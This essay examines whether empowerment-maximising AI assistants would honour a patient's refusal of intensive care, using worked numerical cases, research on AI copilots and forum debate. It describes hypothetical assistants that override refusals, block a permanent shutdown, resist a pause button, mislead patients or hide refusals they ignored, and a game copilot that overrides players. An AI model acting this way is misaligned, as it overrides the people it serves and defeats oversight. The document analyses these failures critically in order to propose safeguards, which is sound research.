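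Heitzig and Potham argue more generally that their assistant will delay an irreversible action, because the person then keeps the choice for longer. They argue that it will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could never reach the goal behind the order. Their proof does not extend to refusing treatment, because it assumes that the assistant's objective counts only present power and that, as in the example, neither order reduces what the person can do later.

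Applying their equations to the invented case gives a different answer. Never obeying an order to stop treatment removes one of five goals, which raises the penalty from 2.4 to 3.0, while obeying at once raises it to 7.3. If the assistant gives later months full weight and expects the patient to refuse, it does better by never obeying.

A binding promise from the assistant would not necessarily help a patient who refuses treatment. Heitzig and Potham prove that their assistant would do best to commit itself to the policy it would have followed anyway. If that policy is to continue treatment, the assistant would promise to continue it, and the patient would at least know what to expect.

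The assistant treats being switched off the same way, accepting a reversible shutdown and blocking a permanent one. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the assistant running and 90 without it. The assistant leaves a button that pauses it working if the chance of someone pressing it at each step is below about one in 11, but it disables a button that destroys it unless the chance of its use is negligible.

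Even the pause button may be less secure than this suggests. With ξ and η at 1, Heitzig and Potham's appendix gives *b* bits of power a penalty of 1/*b*, but the equations in their main text give 2⁻ᵇ. Using 2⁻ᵇ lowers the limit for the pause button from about one in 11 to about one in 1,000. A patient who depended heavily on the assistant could then find it hard to pause the assistant, let alone dismiss it.

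Heitzig and Potham's hypothesis about self-harm comes closest to describing the two-step decision. They expect their assistant to weigh the power people gain from having the means to harm themselves against the power they would lose by using them. It would provide the means only if it believed the person would most probably not use them. Medicine and the law distinguish refusing treatment from self-harm, but the two work the same way in the equations, because having either option adds to a person's power and using it takes power away.

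Another, more worrying hypothesis from Heitzig and Potham is that the assistant might mislead people about one another's behaviour when accurate beliefs would reduce their ability to reach goals. For example, it might let a patient believe that nobody could look after them at home.

The hypothesis about social norms suggests that the assistant would honour refusals. Patients and doctors expect hospitals to honour them, and an assistant that broke this norm would make it harder for everyone to plan. Some patients accept a trial of intensive care only because they trust doctors to stop when asked. Without that trust, they might refuse the trial, and an assistant serving many patients would have to count the months of life they lost as a result. This gives the assistant a reason to maintain patients' trust, but it could also do that by hiding the refusals it ignored.

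### When it would not press treatment

An empowerment assistant would accept a refusal if the treatment took away more influence than it saved. Suppose intensive care left the patient only two outcomes to choose between each month. If the right to stop counted as a third outcome, a full year of treatment would be worth 19.0 bits, compared with 20 for comfort care. The assistant would then support a patient who refused treatment, but it would also press comfort care on a patient who wanted the extra months.

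A short horizon would also prevent the pressure. With goal-based power and death as a lasting state, comfort care ranks ahead in the invented case if the assistant discounts later months by more than about 26% a month. At that rate, a month one year away counts less than 3% as much as the present month. But the assistant would then make bad decisions for patients who could recover. For example, it might oppose an operation because the patient would be unconscious for a few hours and weak for several weeks.

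The method Ellis and colleagues used for their coding assistant looks only one action ahead, and it could even help a patient refuse treatment. If the patient's refusal were predictable from what they had already written, a similar assistant would fill it in. But if the assistant had learned from the records of patients who mostly accepted treatment, it might fill in an acceptance instead.

Finally, the objective could give credit for obeyed orders. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the theory, which encourages the assistant to promise obedience. The assistant assumes that people expect the worst from it unless a promise rules that out. A promise to respond to certain commands then helps people act on their goals without the assistant needing to know what those goals are. Heitzig and Potham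 say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism.

Even so, obedience counts only for the power it gives people. A promise to honour refusals would add some power in every month of life, but each refusal could shorten life by many months. To reliably outweigh that loss, obedience would need its own weight in the objective.

### The copilot that would not land

The nearest experiment to an assistant resisting a person's final choice involves a video game. In Lunar Lander, a player fires a spacecraft's main engine and side thrusters to land between two flags. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained a software copilot that could replace the player's commands. It could see the player's last 20 commands but not where the flags were. Its reward had two parts:

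reward = reward for landing at the flags + weight × estimate of the player's empowerment

The estimate was a rough substitute for empowerment. At each moment, the program simulated ten random sequences of actions and measured how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied.

Twenty people played a spacecraft-landing game 50 times with each of two copilots. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included empowerment with a small weight (0.001), compared with 17% when it did not include empowerment. The empowerment copilot slowed the spacecraft and kept it stable, which made it easier to steer.

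When the empowerment term was weighted too heavily, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Landing reduces the empowerment estimate because a spacecraft on the ground can't reach as many places as one in the air. The players wanted to land, and the copilot was also rewarded for landing, but the empowerment term outweighed that reward. Du and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant which mainly optimises empowerment can prevent landing altogether.

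This case partly resembles a patient refusing treatment. In both, a person wants to do something that ends their other options, and the assistant's objective penalises it. But Du and colleagues report the hovering only as an observation and give no success rates for the higher weights.

Another of their experiments gives a reason not to replace empowerment with guesses about what people want. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant tried to infer the person's destination from a long list, the person reached it in 50% of trials. The assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true destination, and the person could not correct the mistake. With empowerment as the objective, the person succeeded every time but took more steps. A medical assistant that wrongly inferred a wish to stop treatment could make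 a mistake just as hard to correct.

### What researchers tested next

Later empowerment assistants were tested on harder tasks, but none involved medical choices. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used a grid with more obstacles and Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Its proof that empowerment helps people get what they want assumes that a person can reach any state given unlimited time. A dead patient can't reach any other state, so the proof doesn't apply to choices about dying.

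Ellis and colleagues tested their assistant on programming, a realistic task but still one without irreversible decisions. A language model played the programmer, and its success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with their assistant than with one trained more conventionally.

In a hospital, it also matters whose empowerment the assistant serves. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a nurse's robot that gets in a patient's way, but their experiments used grids containing a user, an assistant and a bystander. The assistant learned to move boxes in ways that increased the user's empowerment. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions, it left the bystander with less empowerment than a reference assistant did. If a hospital assistant served the doctor or nurse, the patient would be the bystander.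 A refusal could then limit the staff's options, and the assistant would give no weight to the patient's own influence.

### The debate over pure empowerment

The clearest argument about people who want to give up options took place on an internet forum. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values, because knowledge, health, wealth and influence help people achieve almost any long-term goal. An AI that increases these lets people pursue whatever they value.

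In the comments, Zhao objects that people don't always want as many options as possible. At some point, they want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even if that leaves them fewer options, as when tourists board a submarine for a deep dive or protesters have themselves tied to a tree. Zhao cites the hovering copilot as evidence, and decided against a research project on human empowerment partly because of this objection. A patient who refuses intensive care to die at home is making the same kind of commitment.

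Another commenter, JenniferRM, asks how such a system would respond to someone who chose to end a very long and full life. Cannell accepts that a system devoted solely to a person's empowerment "would not want you to ever give up", but adds that this might not matter if it had already made the person powerful enough. JenniferRM answers that if the person had to overpower or negotiate with the system, its design would have failed. This objection is stronger for a patient in intensive care, who could not overpower the system.

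One of Cannell's two main replies to Zhao is that people who want to die usually want their suffering to end, and nearly all of them would choose to live if they could do so without it. Cannell argues that a well-aligned system would remove the suffering and keep the person alive, and so sees empowerment's aim of keeping people alive as a point in its favour.

The other reply is that the copilot hovered because the game was too short. If fuel were limited, a crash meant death and the crew had years of work to do after landing, an assistant that looked far enough ahead would land safely. Suppose, for example, that hovering gives 4 bits a minute until the fuel runs out after 10 minutes, while landing gives 2 bits a minute for years. Hovering gives more over 10 minutes (40 bits to 20), but landing gives more over an hour (120 bits to 40).

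Cannell describes a planning experiment that supports this. An assistant that did not know a person's goal tried to keep many places within the person's reach. It stopped the person from entering a narrow tunnel when it looked only a short way ahead, but when it looked further ahead, it moved aside and the person reached a large reward at the other end.

Zhao doubts that any fixed horizon would work, because an assistant with too short a horizon overlooks later benefits and one with too long a horizon never lets people spend what they have. Cannell agrees that empowerment always favours long-term options over immediate enjoyment and suggests using learned human values for the short term.

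### When the suffering cannot be removed

Cannell's first reply works well for some patients. A person may refuse treatment because of pain that a specialist could relieve, treatable depression, or a mistaken fear of being a burden. An assistant that found and dealt with such problems before the patient made a final decision would do a lot of good.

But suppose the patient in the invented case is breathless and in pain throughout intensive care, and doctors have tried everything that might help without making the patient unconscious. Then the patient cannot choose life without the suffering, which is what Cannell expects people to choose.

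Cannell also appeals to what the person would have wanted before the suffering began. For this patient, that argument could support the refusal, because earlier wishes do not always favour survival. Since the assistant cannot undo the lung disease, it could ask what the patient, when well, would have wanted in this situation. Some people record in advance that they would want comfort care. Earlier wishes can be mistaken, however, as some patients with locked-in syndrome discover.

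Looking further ahead makes the pressure on this patient worse. The table adds up the bits over different numbers of months.

| Months counted | Intensive care | Comfort care |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 24 | 20 |

The assistant has no reason to oppose comfort care if its horizon is ten months or less, but it favours intensive care if the horizon is longer. In Lunar Lander, a longer horizon solves the problem because the crew has much to do after landing. But the patient who goes home has only five months to live, so a longer horizon only adds months after their death.

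Cannell expects future technology to cure disease and perhaps to let people live on as software, which would make cases like this rare, but patients deciding about intensive care today have to choose among existing treatments.

Among those treatments, deep sedation comes closest to what Cannell proposes, because it removes the suffering without ending the patient's life. But an empowerment assistant would oppose sedation too, since it would leave the patient with 0 bits of empowerment.

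## What changes would make such an assistant respect refusal?

The surest change is to make a competent patient's informed refusal a hard constraint on the assistant, regardless of what it calculates. Designers could instead adjust the objective by adding a term for experience, moving the zero point or weighting the patient's goals. Any of these can make comfort care score highest in the invented case, but the assistant would still respect only refusals that its own calculation supports.

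### Add a term for experience

Suppose the assistant adds up bits as before, but also awards *k* bits for each month at full quality of life, and proportionally fewer for worse months:

Intensive care: 24 + (12 × 0.2 × *k*) = 24 + 2.4*k*

Comfort care: 20 + (5 × 0.55 × *k*) = 20 + 2.75*k*

Comfort care scores higher only if *k* is more than about 11.4, which means that a month at full quality must be worth nearly three times the 4 bits of influence the patient has in a month at home. Someone has to set *k*, and information theory provides no basis for choosing it. Surveys of patients might provide one, but the assistant would then depend on the kind of preference data its designers hoped to do without.

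The threshold also depends on technical details that have nothing to do with the patient. If a more detailed model of the world gives the patient one extra bit a month under both plans, the threshold rises from 11.4 to 31.4, so an engineer could reverse the recommendation by accident. Counting the right to stop treatment as a fifth option in intensive care raises the original threshold to 22.5. With goal-based power and death as a lasting state, a month at full quality would have to offset the penalty for about 12 months of being dead.

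The assistant would not respect some refusals at any exchange rate *k*. With the higher quality weights that illustrated the new UK value set (0.3 and 0.62), intensive care scores better than comfort care on both bits and quality, so the assistant would choose it whatever *k* is. A patient who refuses treatment for religious reasons may not expect refusing to improve their quality of life. A very high *k* would also lead the assistant to press comfort care on patients who want the extra months.

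### Move the zero point

A designer could instead subtract a fixed amount, *c*, from every month of life, so that a month with very little influence counts as a loss:

Intensive care: 12 × (2 − *c*)

Comfort care: 5 × (4 − *c*)

Comfort care scores higher if *c* is more than about 0.57 bits. A small penalty is enough because it applies 12 times in the longer life and only 5 times in the shorter one.

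The drawback is that the lives of people with very few options would count as worse than being dead. A locked-in patient whose carers misread one yes-or-no answer in ten has 0.53 bits, so the assistant would score that patient's death as an improvement, even if the patient was happy. If the right to stop treatment counts as an option, *c* has to exceed 1.12 bits, and even a patient whose carers never misread an answer falls below *c*. Goal-based power has the same problem, because comfort care scores highest only if death counts as about 1.4 bits instead of 0.

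QALYs can be negative too, but their negative values come from people's judgements of how bad a state would be, whereas here they would come only from a lack of options, which is a poor guide to whether a life is worth living. Ignoring any influence above a threshold, as measures of sufficient capability do, would not help either. With a threshold of 2 bits a month, comfort care's total falls from 20 to 10 and intensive care's stays at 24.

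### Weight goals by what the patient wants

Heitzig and Potham suggest exploring a middle ground between their approach and the assistance game. The assistant would start without knowing a person's goals, form beliefs about them from experience, and weight each goal by its estimated probability. By changing how fast the assistant learns and forgets, designers could place it anywhere between a purely empowering system and one that pursues what it thinks the person wants.

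Suppose the assistant lists 11 possible goals for a patient. Ten require the patient to be alive in six months, and the eleventh is to die at home. Intensive care keeps the first ten possible, while comfort care secures only the last. If the assistant counts all goals equally, it favors intensive care by ten goals to one. If it weights each goal by how likely the patient is to hold it, it favors comfort care once it thinks it more likely than not that the patient wants to die at home.

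The assistant starts by giving that goal a probability of 1 in 11. Suppose that patients who have the goal refuse intensive care 90% of the time when asked, and that other patients do so 10% of the time, by mistake or in confusion. One refusal raises the probability to 47%, which is not quite enough for the assistant to stop treatment. A second refusal, if independent of the first, raises it to 89%, and the assistant stops. If the assistant also forgets, an old refusal gradually counts for less, and the patient has to keep repeating it.

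Of the three remedies, this one responds most to the individual patient, and questionnaires like those of Zhong and Wang could help to set the weights. But it again requires inferring preferences, which Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid. It also treats a refusal as one piece of evidence among others about what the patient wants, whereas in medical ethics and law a competent patient's refusal settles the question.

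### Make refusal a limit

A designer can implement this rule by removing a treatment from the assistant's available actions as soon as a competent patient refuses it. The assistant then maximises empowerment with the actions that remain. In the invented case, it could arrange nursing, equipment and visits that give the patient more options during the five months at home. Empowerment is a much more attractive objective when the assistant doesn't use it to decide whether the patient goes home.

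Whether a limit makes the assistant respect refusal depends on what the limit protects. Heitzig and Potham mention that power itself could serve as a limit, for example by requiring that a person's long-term power never fall while the assistant pursues some other aim. Such a rule could forbid comfort care, because going home lowers the patient's long-term power. They warn that the requirement might be impossible to meet, and it would be for a dying patient whose power falls whatever anyone does.

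If refusal stays inside the objective, even a large penalty for overriding it can fail to protect the patients with the most life to lose. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of treatment algorithms, advises against relying on penalties alone for firm clinical exclusions, because an algorithm can accept a penalty in exchange for enough reward elsewhere. A penalty of 100 bits would protect the patient in the invented case, since overriding that refusal gains at most about 8 bits. But a 40-year-old who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds might have 30 years ahead at 4 bits a month, or 1,440 bits, which far exceeds the penalty.

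Zhao also doubts that limiting violations on average is enough when a rare violation is severe. If a rule allowed the assistant to override 1% of refusals, it would score highest on its objective by overriding the patients with the longest lives ahead of them. Zhao suggests that safety may require restricting individual actions and giving clinicians authority to intervene.

Even under a strict limit, the assistant scores higher if the patient never refuses or if the refusal does not count, so it still has an incentive to prevent refusals. If the assistant itself assessed whether patients were competent, a finding of incapacity in the invented case would raise its score by up to 7.9 bits. The limit therefore has to cover how the assistant presents the choice and how quickly it acts on the answer, and someone else has to judge whether the refusal is valid.

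### Doubtful capacity and pressure from others

Questions about whether a refusal is valid will come up often. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites research in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when key decisions were due. In psychiatric wards, the average was around 40% to 45%.

When the loss of capacity is likely to be temporary, as in delirium, there is a good case for continuing treatment and asking again later, unless the patient refused that treatment in advance. The patient can still have it withdrawn after recovering, so the empowerment assistant's preference for keeping options open is sensible here. In borderline cases, requiring an independent assessor to decide by a deadline would stop the assistant from prolonging doubt about the patient's capacity, possibly indefinitely.

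A refusal can also reflect pressure from others. In an article by Kusterbeck, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong warns that an inheritance or medical bills can motivate surrogate decision-makers to let a patient die against the patient's wishes. Relatives with the same motives could press a competent patient to refuse treatment. A doctor can check for such pressure by talking to the patient alone and asking about worries over money. But a patient may freely decide to spare the family a burden, and the doctor should respect that decision.

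Patients can also be pressured to accept treatment. In the same article by Kusterbeck, Sinnott-Armstrong adds that love can lead relatives to keep a patient alive even when they know this is against the patient's wishes. In the Japanese breast cancer survey, relatives who disagreed with the patient usually favoured continuing treatment. An assistant should therefore check for coercion when a patient accepts treatment as well as when a patient refuses it. If it checked only refusals, the safeguard would become another obstacle to refusing.

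### Patients who cannot speak

When a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, relatives or doctors usually try to choose as the patient would have chosen. They get it wrong about one time in three, according to a figure cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers hope software can do better.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine in Munich, presents the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. It uses survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners,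 and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

An accuracy of about 70% still means a wrong answer for about three people in ten. How good that is depends on how evenly opinion was divided. If 65% of a population wants resuscitation, a program that always answers yes is right 65% of the time. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, although resuscitating someone who did not want it is a different mistake from letting someone die who wanted to be resuscitated.

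Language models have had similar success when they learn from a patient's other answers. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. But in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), examples of a person's earlier decisions about who should receive a donated organ barely helped language models predict the next one. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82%, so the examples did contain enough information for better predictions.

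Sim and colleagues had 15 adults aged 40 or over each train an assistant built on GPT-4o to stand in for them by telling it what mattered to them. The participants then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live, and agreed with the assistant's decisions about resuscitation 86.7% of the time. This is encouraging, but the group was very small and had only just told the assistant their preferences. Some participants wanted the assistant only to help them think, while others would let it act for them if a human approved the decision.

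### Should a prediction count as a refusal?

One objection to predictors of patient preferences is that they may predict a choice correctly but for the wrong reasons. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a treatment decision should reflect the patient's own values, not what people of the same age, race or income tend to choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose to meet this objection by training a language model on material from the patient, such as interviews, health records and emails.

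Critics reply that such a model might still fall back on the majority view in its original training data while imitating the patient's voice. Two of those critics, Starke and Jox, later developed the Swiss predictor. Privacy is also a concern, and social media posts may show only the side of a person they want others to see. Earp and colleagues answer that people could choose in advance which data to include, and that the model could run on a local computer.

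Families may find it hard to disagree with a numerical prediction. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional and leave responsibility with people, but they quote a reviewer who expects relatives to feel obliged to use it anyway. They agree that this could happen and recommend small trials first. *Patient preference predictors revisited* makes the more practical objection that predictors leave out the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. After a severe brain injury, for example, the right decision may change as the prognosis becomes clearer.

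Earp and colleagues also say that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even if the person would have chosen differently. Their example is a patient whose extreme fear of needles would have led them to refuse intravenous drugs. This approach makes sense for someone who can no longer decide, but it would let an assistant dismiss any refusal by a competent patient as the product of fear. Designers should therefore not use predictors for patients who can speak for themselves.

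For patients who can't decide for themselves, a prediction is useful evidence for the person deciding, but at 70% accuracy it should not trigger a binding limit. Prediction may be better used to draft an advance directive, a record of wishes for future care, which the patient can correct while still competent so that the result is their own decision. Funer and Hempeler want more investment in digital tools for this kind of planning and fear that enthusiasm for prediction will displace it.

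Earp and colleagues respond that decades of promoting advance planning have had limited success, citing a review that found no evidence that such planning influences medical decisions at the end of life. The SUPPORT nurses likewise had little apparent effect when they passed on patients' wishes to doctors. Both results strengthen the case for a limit, because a recorded wish does little if nobody has to act on it.

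### How language models decide now

Patients already ask general-purpose language models for medical advice. These models do not maximise empowerment, but some still give the patient's wishes little weight.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models and 25 American physicians. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. The researchers labelled each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) four values: autonomy, the patient's good, avoiding harm, and justice. A statistical model then estimated how much each value mattered to whoever was choosing:

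log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ weight of value × (label for option 1 − label for option 2)

The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Eight of the models had priorities within the range found among individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. An option violated autonomy if it overrode or disregarded the patient's expressed preferences, so autonomy's share is close to a direct measure of respect for refusal.

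The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the top value changed for half of the models when other physicians relabelled the options. However, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians, so their gap seems real. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and may not represent doctors in general.

Models also gave much more uniform advice than the physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of physicians chose the same option. Yet the typical model, asked the same question ten times, gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. Its explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, but this did not make its choice less predictable. A patient who disagrees with one doctor can look for another with different priorities, but a hospital that relies on a single model applies the same priorities to every patient.

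The choice of model also matters. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) asked five models 60 yes-or-no questions about medical ethics. On average, two models gave the same answer 79% of the time, while individual models gave the same answer in all three attempts in 85% to 100% of cases.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported more favourable results on autonomy. All 11 models tested chose autonomy over the patient's medical good when the two conflicted directly. Across all 208 cases, though, the models chose justice most often, usually as equal shares of resources. Fewer than one in eight of the cases with an identifiable type of patient involved an adult deciding about their own care, so the models may not favour autonomy in the same way when a competent adult refuses intensive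 care.

The models' answers also varied with who was supposed to be deciding. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that favoured autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the decision belonged to an individual as when it belonged to a committee. Some of that difference may come from other differences between the cases, since Zhao and colleagues did not vary only the decision-maker. But if the wording does matter, a hospital could weaken a model's support for refusal by describing the decision as the care team's.

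Developers have released newer models since these tests, and Chandak and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the versions they used. A hospital would need to test the version it plans to install and repeat the test after every update.
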